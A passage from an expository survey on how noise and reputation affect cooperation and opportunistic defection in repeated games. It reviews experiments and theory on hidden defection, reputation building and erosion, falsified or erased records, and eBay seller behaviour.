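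In the first round of the repeated game, 40% of subjects with random payoffs cooperated, compared with 61% of those with fixed payoffs. Slow learning does not explain this difference, because subjects had not yet learned anything. Bereby-Meyer and Roth answer that two of the four fixed-payoff sessions also started at 50%, the same as the highest random-payoff session, and cooperation still became established in them. With only three random-payoff sessions, however, a low starting rate that arose by chance could still have contributed to the result.

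The responses to mutual cooperation matter most for studying hidden defection. After a round in which both players had visibly cooperated, subjects with random payoffs defected 32% of the time if they had lost their lottery and 17% if they had won. Since losses were far more common, the overall rate was about 30%, twice the 15% among subjects who saw irrelevant lotteries. Both groups' figures include rounds near the known end. Random payoffs alone can therefore double the rate of apparently unprovoked defection, even when they cannot hide a defection.

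### When random payoffs also hide actions

In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) studied random payoffs that also hid the partner's action. Eighty subjects at Purdue University each played ten supergames with δ = 0.9. Each player earned 48 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 60 and a lone cooperator 13. For 36 subjects, the computer added a random number between −24 and 24 to each player's payoff in every round. Subjects saw their own payoff and whether the partner's was above or below a benchmark they had chosen, but not the partner's action.

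A cooperator who received more than 37 points could be certain that the partner had cooperated, and one who received fewer than 24 could be certain that the partner had defected. A payoff from 24 to 37 points was possible whether the partner had cooperated or defected. After each round, subjects estimated the probability that their partner had cooperated and could earn extra points for accurate estimates.

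| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| C in the very first round | 57% | 61% |
| C in supergames 1 to 3 | 66% | 45% |
| C in supergames 8 to 10 | 68% | 37% |
| Always defect, supergames 8 to 10 (estimated) | 4% | 38% |
| Tit-for-tat, supergames 8 to 10 (estimated) | 54% | 15% |

Evans and Sesmero attribute the difference mainly to errors of inference. When the payoff was ambiguous, subjects misjudged their partner's action about a third of the time. They argue that such errors not only cause mistaken punishments but also make any strategy that responds to the partner harder to follow, so more players always defect.

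They also suggest that some subjects defected for the higher payoff because they expected the benefit of the doubt, which would be opportunistic defection if those subjects had been cooperating before. In support, they point out that defection after apparent cooperation was more common with noise. Converting their table's shares of all rounds into response rates shows that subjects who thought their partner had cooperated then defected 36% of the time with noise, compared with 9% without.

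Players who always defected could account for most of this large difference. Defection after perceived cooperation made up 16% of all rounds in the noisy treatment. If a third of subjects always defected, and they believed that their partner had cooperated in a third of rounds, they alone would produce 11 of those 16 percentage points without having any cooperative record to exploit. Evans and Sesmero began their estimates with the twenty strategies of Fudenberg and colleagues and kept every strategy with a statistically significant share. They dropped the false cooperator, which was one of the twenty, because its share was not significant.

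The noise also hid only 29% of defections. In the other 71%, the victim's payoff fell outside the doubtful range, so the victim could be certain that the partner had defected. A defection gained 12 points, but the defector would have lost about 22 points on average if the partner retaliated for just one round, and only when certain. In theory, then, a pair could have deterred defection without ever punishing an innocent player.

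The treatment without noise also removed the random payoffs, so comparing the two treatments does not show how much of the fall in cooperation came from hidden actions. The kind of slow learning that Bereby-Meyer and Roth describe could also have contributed. It would not explain everything, since cooperation with noise fell over the session instead of staying flat. But players who find cooperation unrewarding early on may learn to defect, which gives their partners less reason to cooperate.

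To separate the effect of random payoffs from that of hidden actions, an experimenter needs a treatment with random payoffs and visible actions. The New York experiment had one, its perfect-monitoring treatment, and cooperation was no lower with private signals. This suggests that random payoffs, rather than hidden actions, caused at least part of the fall in cooperation at Purdue. Evans and Sesmero instead point out that New York subjects received a signal of known accuracy, while Purdue subjects had to work out for themselves what a payoff implied. Even when the payoff left no doubt, Purdue subjects got it wrong about 8% of the time.

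### When chance can take the blame

Players may also care about what others think of them, even when no one can punish them. The clearest evidence comes from games played only once, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. A selfish choice carries no risk of retaliation, yet many dictators give away exactly half.

In *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm* (2009), Andreoni and Bernheim explain this by assuming that people value fairness to different degrees and also like others to think them fair. A dictator who gives slightly less than half keeps a little more money but appears to care less about fairness, so many give exactly half and few give just under it. The theory also fits earlier findings that dictators keep more when anonymous or when the experimenter obscures their part in the outcome.

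*Reputation*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, describes how Andreoni and Bernheim tested the theory by sometimes letting chance impose a selfish division. The dictator had $20 to divide. A computer chose at random between giving everything to the dictator and giving everything to the receiver, and its choice sometimes replaced the dictator's. The receiver did not see the computer's choice, so a receiver who got nothing could not tell whether the dictator or the computer was responsible.

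The strength of this cover depends on how often the computer decides. Suppose 30% of dictators would keep everything when they decide.

| Chance that the computer decides | Chance that a receiver who gets nothing had a selfish dictator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 64% |
| 1/2 | 38% |
| 3/4 | 17% |

The computer provides less cover as more dictators keep everything. If the computer decided half the time and 60% of dictators chose to keep everything, a receiver who got nothing would be right to blame the dictator in 55% of cases.

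The theory predicts that when the computer decides more often, fewer dictators will give half and more will give exactly the amount that the computer sometimes imposes. It also predicts that when that amount changes, the selfish gifts will change with it. If the computer's unfavourable division left the receiver with $1 instead of nothing, dictators who wanted to hide their selfishness would give $1. This second prediction is especially useful for identifying concealment, because a selfish dictator who was indifferent to appearances would keep the extra dollar, so one who gives it up is paying to make the choice look like chance. Andreoni and Bernheim's experiments confirmed both predictions.

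Steven Tadelis found a similar effect in a trust game in 2007. Trustees betrayed their partner less often when the partner would find out what they had done than when a bad result could have been due to chance. The likely motive is shame, which depends on what other people know, because guilt would have troubled the trustees just as much when their choice was hidden.

These experiments show that some people use noise to hide selfish choices, which repeated-game experiments have mostly failed to detect. But they do not show opportunistic defection as defined here. The players had no cooperative history and no future rounds together, so hiding a selfish choice spared them only embarrassment. Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators were also not anonymous, whereas players in most repeated-game experiments do not know who their partner is and have less of an image to protect. This may be one reason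 why noise made so little difference to defection after clean rounds in New York.

A player who hides a defection in a repeated game could be avoiding retaliation, embarrassment or both. Combining two of these designs would help to separate these motives. Players would know that a round was the last, as in some of Reuben and Suetens's treatments, and the computer would sometimes reverse their moves. A defector in that round would have no retaliation to fear, so if players defected more with the noise than without it, the most likely explanation would be concern for appearances.

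## Building a good reputation and then exploiting it

A player who cooperates for several rounds and then defects may have planned both from the start. Early cooperation builds the partner's trust, which makes the later defection more profitable. This can work even when the partner sees every move, because the partner cannot tell from moves alone whether the player cooperates on principle or out of calculation.

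Economists study such plans with models of reputation, in which players differ in type. A commitment type follows a fixed strategy whatever the incentives, for example by repaying every loan. An opportunistic type, which some authors call "normal" or "rational", does whatever earns the most over the whole game. A player's reputation is the probability others assign to that player being the commitment type.

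### Imitating a cooperator until the end is near

Backward induction predicts defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length, yet experimental subjects usually cooperate for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed, in a model without noise, that a small doubt about one player can explain this cooperation.

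Suppose Ann and Bob see each other's moves exactly. Ann cares only about her payoff, but Bob thinks there is a small probability, *q*, that she can only play tit-for-tat. The argument has four steps:

1. If Ann makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, she gives herself away. Backward induction then leads both players to defect in every remaining round, and she earns nothing more.
2. Bob can always cooperate until Ann defects and then defect himself. If he cooperated in the last round and *n* rounds remain, this earns him at least *qn* − *l* on average, so a long future is valuable to him even if *q* is small.
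3. If Ann plays tit-for-tat, her total payoff stays within 1 + *g* + *l* of Bob's, because she answers each of his defections at once. A long future is therefore valuable to her too.
4. Defecting on a cooperating Bob earns her 1 + *g* once. If enough rounds remain, she does better by keeping up the imitation.

Ann therefore plays tit-for-tat for certain as long as the number of rounds left exceeds

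2 + (2 + 2*g* + 4*l*)/*q*.

With *g* = *l* = 1/3 and *q* = 10%, this is 42 rounds, so she imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 58 rounds of a 100-round game and at least the first 158 of a 200-round game. Bob also has good reason to cooperate, since each defection would bring a round of retaliation. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length.

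The limit is loose. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, it allows defection in the last ten rounds even if Bob is certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, in which case he should defect only in the last round.

Cooperation can last even if Bob knows that Ann is self-interested, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She will go on imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he will pretend to be deceived because he benefits too. The kind of doubt matters more than whether Bob is in doubt. If Bob suspects only that Ann enjoys mutual cooperation, and both know that he doesn't enjoy it, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. If each suspects that the other enjoys it, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection.

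Ann finally defects near the known end of the game. Noise doesn't hide the defection, so Bob sees it and knows what it means. The model explains why a self-interested player would have a long cooperative record by then.

### How a reputation rises before a default

How beliefs change is easier to follow in a lending game. One borrower faces a new lender in each of eight rounds, and every lender sees the borrower's full record. A lender earns 10 by refusing a loan and 40 by making one that the borrower repays, but loses 100 if the borrower defaults. One borrower in three is a commitment type who always repays. An opportunistic borrower earns 10 without a loan, 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting.

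A lender does better to lend than to refuse when the chance of repayment is above 110/140, or about 79%. An opportunist will certainly default in round 8, so the last lender requires a reputation of 79%. If opportunists always repaid before then, lenders would learn nothing from a clean record, and the borrower's reputation would still be 33% in round 8. If they all defaulted in round 7, anyone who repaid would have a perfect reputation, and an opportunist would gain by repaying. In equilibrium, opportunists therefore default at random, just often enough to raise the reputation of those who repay to the level the next lender requires.

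If the reputation is *p* and an opportunist repays with probability *r*, repayment raises the reputation to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

Working backwards from round 8 gives the following figures for a borrower who has repaid every loan so far:

| Round | Reputation before the round | Chance of getting a loan | Chance that an opportunist defaults on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
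| 4 | 33% | 100% | 19% |
| 5 | 38% | 64% | 35% |
| 6 | 49% | 64% | 42% |
| 7 | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| 8 | 79% | 64% | 100% |

The borrower's reputation is highest in the round when an opportunist is certain to default. It rises only because other opportunists have defaulted and dropped out, so the first three repayments, made before any opportunist is tempted to default, don't change it. From round 5 onwards the lenders randomize too, at the rate that makes opportunists indifferent between repaying and defaulting. An opportunist earns 370 points on average, compared with 80 if lenders knew there were no committed borrowers.

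### Reputation with noisy signals

A single default ruins the borrower's reputation in this example because committed borrowers never miss a payment. If they sometimes missed one by accident, lenders would find it harder to tell them apart from opportunists.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, use a game that shows both effects. A long-lived player, here a seller, meets a new buyer in every round. Each cell gives the seller's payoff first:

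| | Buyer places a large order | Buyer places a small order |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes an effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Seller cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single play, the seller cuts corners and the buyer places a small order. In the repeated game, buyers see only a public signal of the seller's effort, which is wrong with probability ε. If buyers know that the seller is opportunistic, even a patient seller can earn an average payoff of at most 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε) in equilibrium. This limit is about 1.88 at ε = 0.1 and 1.25 at ε = 0.3. It is below 2 because buyers must punish bad signals to deter the seller from cutting corners, and some bad signals are mistaken.

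Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that a little doubt about the seller's type removes this ceiling. If buyers give any positive probability to the seller being committed to effort, a sufficiently patient opportunist averages close to 2 or more in every equilibrium. An opportunist can always imitate the committed seller and produce the same pattern of signals. While buyers expect corner-cutting, they see more good signals than they expected, so the seller's reputation tends to rise. Buyers can make this mistake for only a limited time, which has little effect on a patient seller's average payoff.

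Buyers in this game place a large order whenever the chance of effort is above one half. A patient seller with a reputation for making an effort just over half the time could therefore average nearly 2.5, which is more than a seller known for always making an effort could earn.

Noise can also come from a player's own information. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, studied people such as financial "gurus" and company insiders, who can move asset prices by making announcements. The public can compare an announcement with what happens later, but a wrong announcement doesn't prove dishonesty, because honest advisers are sometimes wrong too. They found that opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

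Suppose an honest adviser's forecasts are right 70% of the time, and an opportunist with the same information reverses one forecast in ten. The opportunist is right 66% of the time. If an investor thinks the adviser is equally likely to be either type, one wrong forecast lowers the probability that the adviser is honest only from 50% to 47%. If honest advisers were never wrong, a single wrong forecast would prove that the adviser was dishonest.

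### Why a false reputation cannot last for ever

Cripps and colleagues showed that noise eventually destroys the reputation it helps to protect. They make three assumptions:

1. Every signal is possible whatever the players do, so no signal proves that the seller cut corners.
2. With enough observations, buyers could work out from the frequencies of the signals how a seller who always acted the same way was acting.
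3. Buyers have a single best response to the committed seller's behaviour, and an opportunist facing that response would gain in the current round by acting differently.

Under these assumptions, in every equilibrium, an opportunistic seller's reputation falls towards zero in the long run with probability one.

The proof is by contradiction. If buyers never became sure which type they face, both types would eventually have to produce the same signals, so buyers would have to expect effort from both. They would then place large orders whatever the latest signal. But an opportunist who knew this would cut corners, so buyers would be wrong to expect effort.

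When orders depend only on the seller's current reputation, opportunists in equilibrium must cut corners with some probability in every round. If buyers were sure that an opportunist would make an effort, they would learn nothing from a bad signal and would not respond to it. The opportunist would then have no reason to make the effort.

Each act of cheating does little damage to a strong reputation. Suppose buyers are 99% sure that a seller is committed, signals are wrong 10% of the time, and an opportunist cuts corners in 5% of rounds. A bad signal then lowers the reputation from 99% to about 98.6%. An opportunist produces bad signals 14% of the time, compared with 10% for a committed seller, so at this rate of cheating the reputation will fall to 50% after about 570 rounds on average.

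This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result. Fudenberg and Levine fix the seller's initial reputation and ask what happens if the seller is patient enough, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the seller's patience and ask what happens if the game goes on long enough. As the seller's reputation falls, protecting it takes more patience, eventually more than the seller has. The seller's total payoff, as calculated at the start, also depends mostly on the early rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 500 rounds make up over 99% of that total, so losing the reputation afterwards barely reduces it.

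Cripps and colleagues note that the public also learns the type of Benabou and Laroque's opportunists in the long run if their behaviour depends only on their current reputation. The public's belief in their honesty approaches zero but never reaches it.

A seller who loses a good reputation may still keep some trust. Play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which buyers know that the seller is opportunistic. Fear of punishment can still sustain effort in some of these equilibria, while in others the seller cuts corners forever. With exact observation, a false reputation can be permanent, because the first deviation would reveal the seller's type, so the seller never deviates. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result for noisy observation to reputations that the player cannot observe.

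A reputation can last if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the player's type. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists three mechanisms that theorists have proposed: competition between several long-lived players, types that change over time, and buyers with limited memories.

### Short records and erased records

A player can exploit a reputation repeatedly when others have limited memory. In a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, each new buyer sees only the last few rounds of a seller's conduct. This record is accurate, but old offences drop out of it.

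Suppose the seller's record covers three rounds. A seller who cheats must then behave well for the next three before a buyer sees a clean record. Buyers who arrive in the meantime see the offence and know that the seller is an opportunist, since a committed seller would not have cheated. They still trust the seller a little, and more as the offence gets older, because they know the seller wants to restore the record. Liu and Skrzypacz call the result a "reputation bubble". These informed buyers profit from it at the expense of later ones, who see a clean record and cannot tell whether the seller is committed. After the opportunist cheats one of those later buyers, the cycle begins again.

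Other records lose information when somebody removes it. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), the record is a single mark showing whether a player is in good standing. Clearing marks makes defection more attractive to self-interested players, and if every mark disappears, all self-interested newcomers defect.

Sellers may also remove bad records by bribing or threatening customers who leave bad reviews. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, analyses a market in which an honest seller always supplies good products and never erases anything. An opportunistic seller chooses what to supply and can erase each transaction right afterwards, at a cost *c*. Selling a trusting customer a bad product earns 1 + *g*, compared with 1 for a good product, and *c* is less than *g*. Cheating and erasing therefore always earns more in the current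 round than honest trade. Since this leaves the record unchanged, an opportunist supplies good products only to make the record longer.

Customers see the length of the record but not how long the seller has been in business. This casts suspicion on every seller with a short record. Suppose 90% of sellers are honest, each has a 1% chance of leaving the market after every round, and opportunists cheat and erase every time. An honest seller has an empty record only on arrival, whereas an opportunist has one permanently. Among sellers with empty records, the honest share is

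(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 8%.

If sellers stay ten times as long on average, the share falls below 1%.

An opportunist who builds a long enough record can earn more than an honest seller by cheating trusting customers and erasing the evidence. Yet Pei proves that if sellers are patient and stay in the market long enough, the opportunist's average payoff over the whole game is close to zero, which is what a known cheat would earn. For a short record to be any evidence of honesty, some opportunists must reveal themselves at the start, and they will do so only if imitating an honest seller would earn them no more. This holds even if only a small share of sellers are opportunists. Customers lose little compared with a market where they know each seller's type.

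Pei's result depends on honest and opportunistic sellers both starting with short records. It is less informative about an established seller who begins to bribe reviewers after years of honest trade, which is closer to what concerns customers.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) uses the example of a refurbished-phone seller who can disclose that a phone is poor and lose influence over the buyer, or praise it and put a reputation score at risk. The paper examines whether censored feedback gives such a seller an incentive to build up the score and then exploit it. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025), the marketplace itself may profit from paying to make its ratings less accurate. If the ratings become too inaccurate, good sellers become scarce and buyers stop trusting any seller.

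### Lending games in the laboratory

In 1988, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published an experiment in which subjects played an eight-round lending game much like the one described earlier. Some borrowers had payoffs that made repaying the better choice in every round, and the rest had payoffs that made defaulting tempting. Lenders knew the proportions but not which kind of borrower they faced. The game had no noise, so a default was always the borrower's choice.

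With experience, subjects came fairly close to the predicted pattern. Lenders usually made loans in the early rounds and became more reluctant later. Borrowers with opportunistic payoffs mostly repaid at first and defaulted more often towards the end. But they waited longer to default, and defaulted less often, than the theory predicted.

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders expected some borrowers to repay even when it was against their interest. In the earlier example, if one in six borrowers with opportunistic payoffs would always repay, the starting reputation rises from 33% to 44%, and the first defaults move from round 4 to round 5. They inferred this expectation from subjects' behaviour, so it is a plausible explanation rather than an independent finding.

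### How cooperation ends when players know the last round

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how people learn to defect before a known end. New York University students played up to 30 supergames, each with a randomly chosen partner. Each supergame lasted either four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either "easy" (*g* = 1, *l* = 1.42) or "difficult" (*g* = 3, *l* = 2.83). Subjects saw each other's moves exactly.

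To compare the treatments, Embrey and colleagues calculated how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for grim trigger to earn as much as always defecting. In a game of *H* rounds, this probability is

*l* / (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*).

They chose the payoffs so that it would be the same in two of the treatments.

| | Difficult, 4 rounds | Difficult, 8 rounds | Easy, 4 rounds | Easy, 8 rounds |
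|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required chance of grim trigger | 100% | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| C in round 1, supergames 1 to 15 | 29% | 49% | 49% | 80% |
| C in round 1, supergames 16 to 30 | 20% | 57% | 45% | 88% |
| C in the last round, supergames 1 to 15 | 4% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| C in the last round, supergames 16 to 30 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two treatments with the same required probability, although games were twice as long in one of them. Subjects therefore seem to have cooperated more in longer games because cooperation was worth more, not because they found it harder to reason backward from a more distant final round.

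Subjects increasingly used what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round as long as nobody has defected, then defects for the rest of the supergame. In the easy eight-round treatment, 57% of play fitted such a strategy perfectly in the first supergame and 89% in the last. They found the same trend in every earlier experiment they reanalyzed that allowed the comparison.

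The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round 6 is to defect from round 5. Defecting a round earlier earns *g* more than waiting, and the partner can then reply by defecting from round 4. Cooperation did unravel in this way, but slowly. Among pairs in the easy eight-round treatment who got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier with every ten supergames. Embrey and colleagues used each subject's choices to simulate much longer sessions. In these simulations, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round treatment was still above 80% after 1,000 supergames, while in the other treatments it soon fell below 10%.

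The average round of first defection can hide this unraveling. At first, many subjects defected and then returned to cooperation. As they learned to use threshold strategies, they stopped defecting early by mistake, so the average could move later even while their planned defections moved earlier. This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether people learn to defect sooner.

The false cooperator in the noisy experiments is the threshold strategy that switches to defection in round 2. Almost nobody seemed to use it when games ended at random, but switching in a later round became normal when subjects knew which round was the last. People can therefore cooperate first and defect later, and many are willing to. Some of these defections were probably pre-emptive, though, and exploitation is easier to identify when subjects make a separate choice for the last round, as they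 did in Reuben and Suetens's experiment.

The results fit Kreps and colleagues' theory only loosely. With the easy payoffs, their guarantee applies only when more than 11 rounds remain, even if the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, so it does not cover an eight-round game. Subjects also revised their beliefs from one supergame to the next, which the theory does not address. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative subjects from their simulations, cooperation broke down somewhat faster, but the effect seemed limited. Changing the payoffs had a much larger effect. When subjects from the easy eight-round treatment played the difficult game in the simulations, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 supergames.

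Caleb Cox, Matthew Jones, Kevin Pflum and Paul Healy tested the theory more directly in a 2015 experiment that revealed how subjects had played in the past. If people cooperate only to pass as committed cooperators, cooperation should collapse when there is evidence that they aren't committed, but it remained largely intact. This is a problem for the theory, but a record of past moves doesn't always reveal a player's type. A self-interested player who imitates tit-for-tat leaves the same record as a real tit-for-tat player until the late defections begin. Kreps and colleagues also showed that players may continue to cooperate when each is unsure what the other has concluded. Like the other laboratory studies of reputation described here, this one had no noise.

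### Sellers who are about to leave eBay

Ratings in online marketplaces are noisy, since bad ratings can be undeserved or missing. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu studied the feedback histories of eBay sellers in a 2010 paper. They found that a seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

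A seller who plans to leave has little further use for a good reputation, so the late bad ratings could come from sellers who took payment and sent poor goods or nothing. But bad ratings could also cause sellers to leave, because a seller who happens to receive several loses business and may give up without having cheated anyone. Illness, money trouble or loss of interest could cause both poor service and departure. Ratings alone do not show which sellers cheated on purpose.

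The ratings also miss some dissatisfaction. Pei cites research by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, but that buyers complained to customer service much more often than this figure suggests. Some departing sellers may therefore have cheated buyers without receiving a bad rating. Matching complaints and refunds to the date a seller stopped listing new goods would give a better count of such cheating. These data would be most informative for sellers who left for a known outside reason, such as a change in eBay's fees, because bad ratings would not have caused them to leave.

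## Unreliable reputations among many partners

An eBay buyer seldom deals with the same seller twice, so most buyers rely on a record of how the seller treated other people. They can also buy from someone else. A seller with a bad record may therefore lose many partners instead of one, which makes a bad record a stronger deterrent than a single partner's retaliation. But an error in the record can also mislead everyone who reads it.

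Suppose a record shows a player's last five moves, and noise reverses each move with 15% probability. The table gives the probability of each record for three kinds of player.

| Moves recorded as C | Always cooperates | Defects once every five rounds | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 39% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 or fewer | 16% | 42% | 99.8% |

Anyone could tell these players apart if there were no noise, but with noise a single D in the record is almost as common for a faithful cooperator as for an occasional defector, so the occasional defector can pass as an unlucky cooperator. The faithful cooperator has a mediocre record about one time in six and may lose partners because of it. Noise also makes a perfect record less convincing, since 15% of perfect records belong to occasional defectors if they and faithful cooperators are equally common. It does very little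 to disguise the player who always defects.

Errors that make cooperators look bad and errors that make defectors look good are not necessarily equally harmful. In the simulations of *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, cooperators in groups of four survived even when listeners mistook almost half of the good reports for bad ones. They lost some good partners but still kept defectors out, which mattered more.

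### How strangers should treat one recorded defection

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) analyzes when records of past play can sustain cooperation among strangers. In the model, players from a large population meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Before choosing, each sees *k* moves drawn at random from the partner's past games with other people. Nearly all players maximize their long-run payoff, but a tiny share follow fixed rules regardless of payoff. Because of these few players, someone with more recorded defections is more likely to defect again.

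The outcome depends on whether *g*, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, is larger than *l*, the loss from cooperating with a defector. If *g* is larger, defection is most tempting against partners who are likely to cooperate. Players would then treat partners with good records worse than partners with bad ones, so nobody would have a reason to keep a good record. Heller and Mohlin prove that in this case everyone defects in equilibrium if players respond only to the partner's record.

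If *l* is larger and players see at least two moves, cooperation can survive, and essentially only one pattern of behaviour supports it. Everyone cooperates when a partner's sample contains no D and defects when it contains two or more. When it contains exactly one D, some players defect and others cooperate.

Players cannot all excuse a single D, because a player could then defect occasionally and rarely be punished. Suppose each player sees two of a partner's past moves and Ann defects in 1% of rounds. Only one partner in 10,000 will see two Ds, so she gains from defecting a hundred times as often as she is punished. Players cannot all punish a single D either. Each D appears in the samples of two later partners on average, so it would cause two more Ds, which would cause four, and so on.

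Heller and Mohlin illustrate the solution with an example in which *k* = 2 and the few players with fixed rules choose C or D at random. With *g* = 1 and *l* = 3, one-sixth of ordinary players must punish a single D. Ann's choice when she meets Bob then looks like this:

| Ds in Bob's sample | Chance that Bob defects now | Ann's immediate gain from D | Her expected later loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
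| 0 | almost 0 | 1 | 1.33 | C |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Either |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.33 | D |

The later loss is the same in every row. On average, two later partners will see Ann's D, one-sixth of them will respond with D, and each response lowers her payoff by 1 + *l* = 4. Ann therefore loses by defecting on a partner with a clean sample, even though five-sixths of ordinary players would overlook her D. Leniency is also sensible, because two-thirds of the single Ds players see in this example come from ordinary players who were punishing someone else.

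In theory, cooperation is still an equilibrium when *g* = *l*, as in the Harvard and New York experiments, but it is not evolutionarily stable. A small group of players who adopted another strategy could do at least as well and spread. Heller and Mohlin's results allow for only rare errors in the observed moves.

Cooperation also depends on what the record contains. If outsiders learn only that two people fell out, because checking who was at fault would take too much effort, cooperation survives only if *g* is below (*l* + 1)/2. The same limit applies if outsiders see both players' moves. If they see only how a player treated partners who cooperated, cooperation can be an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma, because nobody spoils their record by punishing a defector.

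### Noisy records and the choice of partners

Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effects of errors in the record in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*. At Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, 384 students played in groups of 12 for at least 25 rounds. Each subject was linked to some of the others and each round chose a single move, C or D, that applied to all of these neighbours. Subjects could see their neighbours' last five moves. In half of the groups, the computer reversed each move with a probability of 15% and told subjects only about reversals of their own moves.

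The computer also let randomly chosen pairs cut or form a link before each round. It picked 6 of the 66 possible pairs in the slow condition and 33 in the fast condition. Either player could cut a link alone, but both had to agree to form one.

| | Slow, no errors | Slow, 15% errors | Fast, no errors | Fast, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in mutual cooperation | 26% | 14% | 29% | 20% |
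| Group's total points per round | 56 | −20 | 96 | 21 |
| Average number of neighbours | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| D after at least four Cs in own last five moves | 14% | 33% | 16% | 30% |

The first row counts intended moves and includes pairs without a link, so it understates how often linked players cooperated. The first three rows average rounds 2 to 21, and the last averages rounds 6 to 21. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the treatments in round 1, so the gap developed during play. Cooperation fell steeply near the end in all four treatments.

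Errors made subjects slower to drop bad partners. When links changed fast, the odds that a subject would cut a link to a neighbour whose record showed at most one cooperative move in five were about 60% lower with errors than without. The odds of offering a new link to such a player more than doubled. Gallo and colleagues explain this as giving the benefit of the doubt, but a subject who always meant to cooperate would have a record that bad only 0.2% of the time. Very few of these neighbours can therefore have been merely unlucky, though some may have been cooperators who were retaliating.

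As a result, errors eliminated cooperators' tendency to link to one another. Without errors and with fast-changing links, subjects who had cooperated in round 1 had more links to one another than expected by chance.

The last row of the table comes closer to measuring opportunistic defection than most measures in this literature. Gallo and colleagues call it "opportunistic play" and argue that players with good records could pass off their defections as noise. The increase is large and statistically significant in both conditions. But the measure doesn't account for whether a player was provoked. A subject with seven neighbours who all meant to cooperate would still see at least one D in 68% of rounds, and many neighbours really were defecting. Some of this "opportunistic play" must therefore be retaliation.

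Another of their analyses handles this problem better by estimating how likely subjects were to switch from C to D, given the share of their neighbours who had just defected. When no neighbour had defected, the estimated odds of switching were about 2.3 times as high with errors as without in the fast condition and 2.7 times as high in the slow one, though the slow estimate could be due to chance. Subjects were less likely to switch with errors than without when more than about half of their neighbours had defected in the fast condition, or two-thirds in the slow one. With errors, subjects retaliated less but defected more readily on neighbours who seemed to be cooperating.

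This is some of the best evidence that noise encourages unprovoked defection, but it is indirect. Groups with errors rarely had a round without any D, so the estimate for that case depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The analysis also looks back only one round, and subjects whose own C had just been changed to D might have defected because they expected punishment. Gallo and colleagues recorded intended moves, so a count restricted to subjects with no D on their own record or their partners' could settle the question, if enough such cases exist.

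### Paying for a better record

In Singapore, errors in the records arose by chance. Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016), in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, instead let players falsify their own records. They recruited 140 students in Lausanne and divided them into seven groups of 20. Subjects could alter their records in four of the groups, and the other three had true records. Every group played two games of 30 rounds, but subjects knew only that a game would last between 20 and 50 rounds.

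Each subject started with four neighbours and again chose one action for all of them. With each neighbour, a subject earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting alone, and nothing otherwise, so *g* = 3/7 and *l* = 0. Under Heller and Mohlin's theory, records could not sustain cooperation with these payoffs, but players in their model cannot refuse a partner.

The record was a number from 0 to 5, which counted the subject's Cs in the last five rounds. Everyone started with a 3, as if they had already played C, D, C, D, C. A round went as follows:

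1. Subjects saw their neighbours' numbers and chose C or D.
2. In the groups with alterable records, they could raise their displayed number at a price of 4 points per unit. The change lasted for one round.
3. They could cut a link to a neighbour and offer one to a randomly chosen player, knowing only the displayed numbers.
4. They accepted or rejected the offers they had received.
5. They received their points, but did not learn what each neighbour had done.

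Even the true record partly hid a defection, because it did not show the order of the moves and subjects could not recognize a neighbour from one round to the next. A player with five Cs who defected once then appeared as a player with four.

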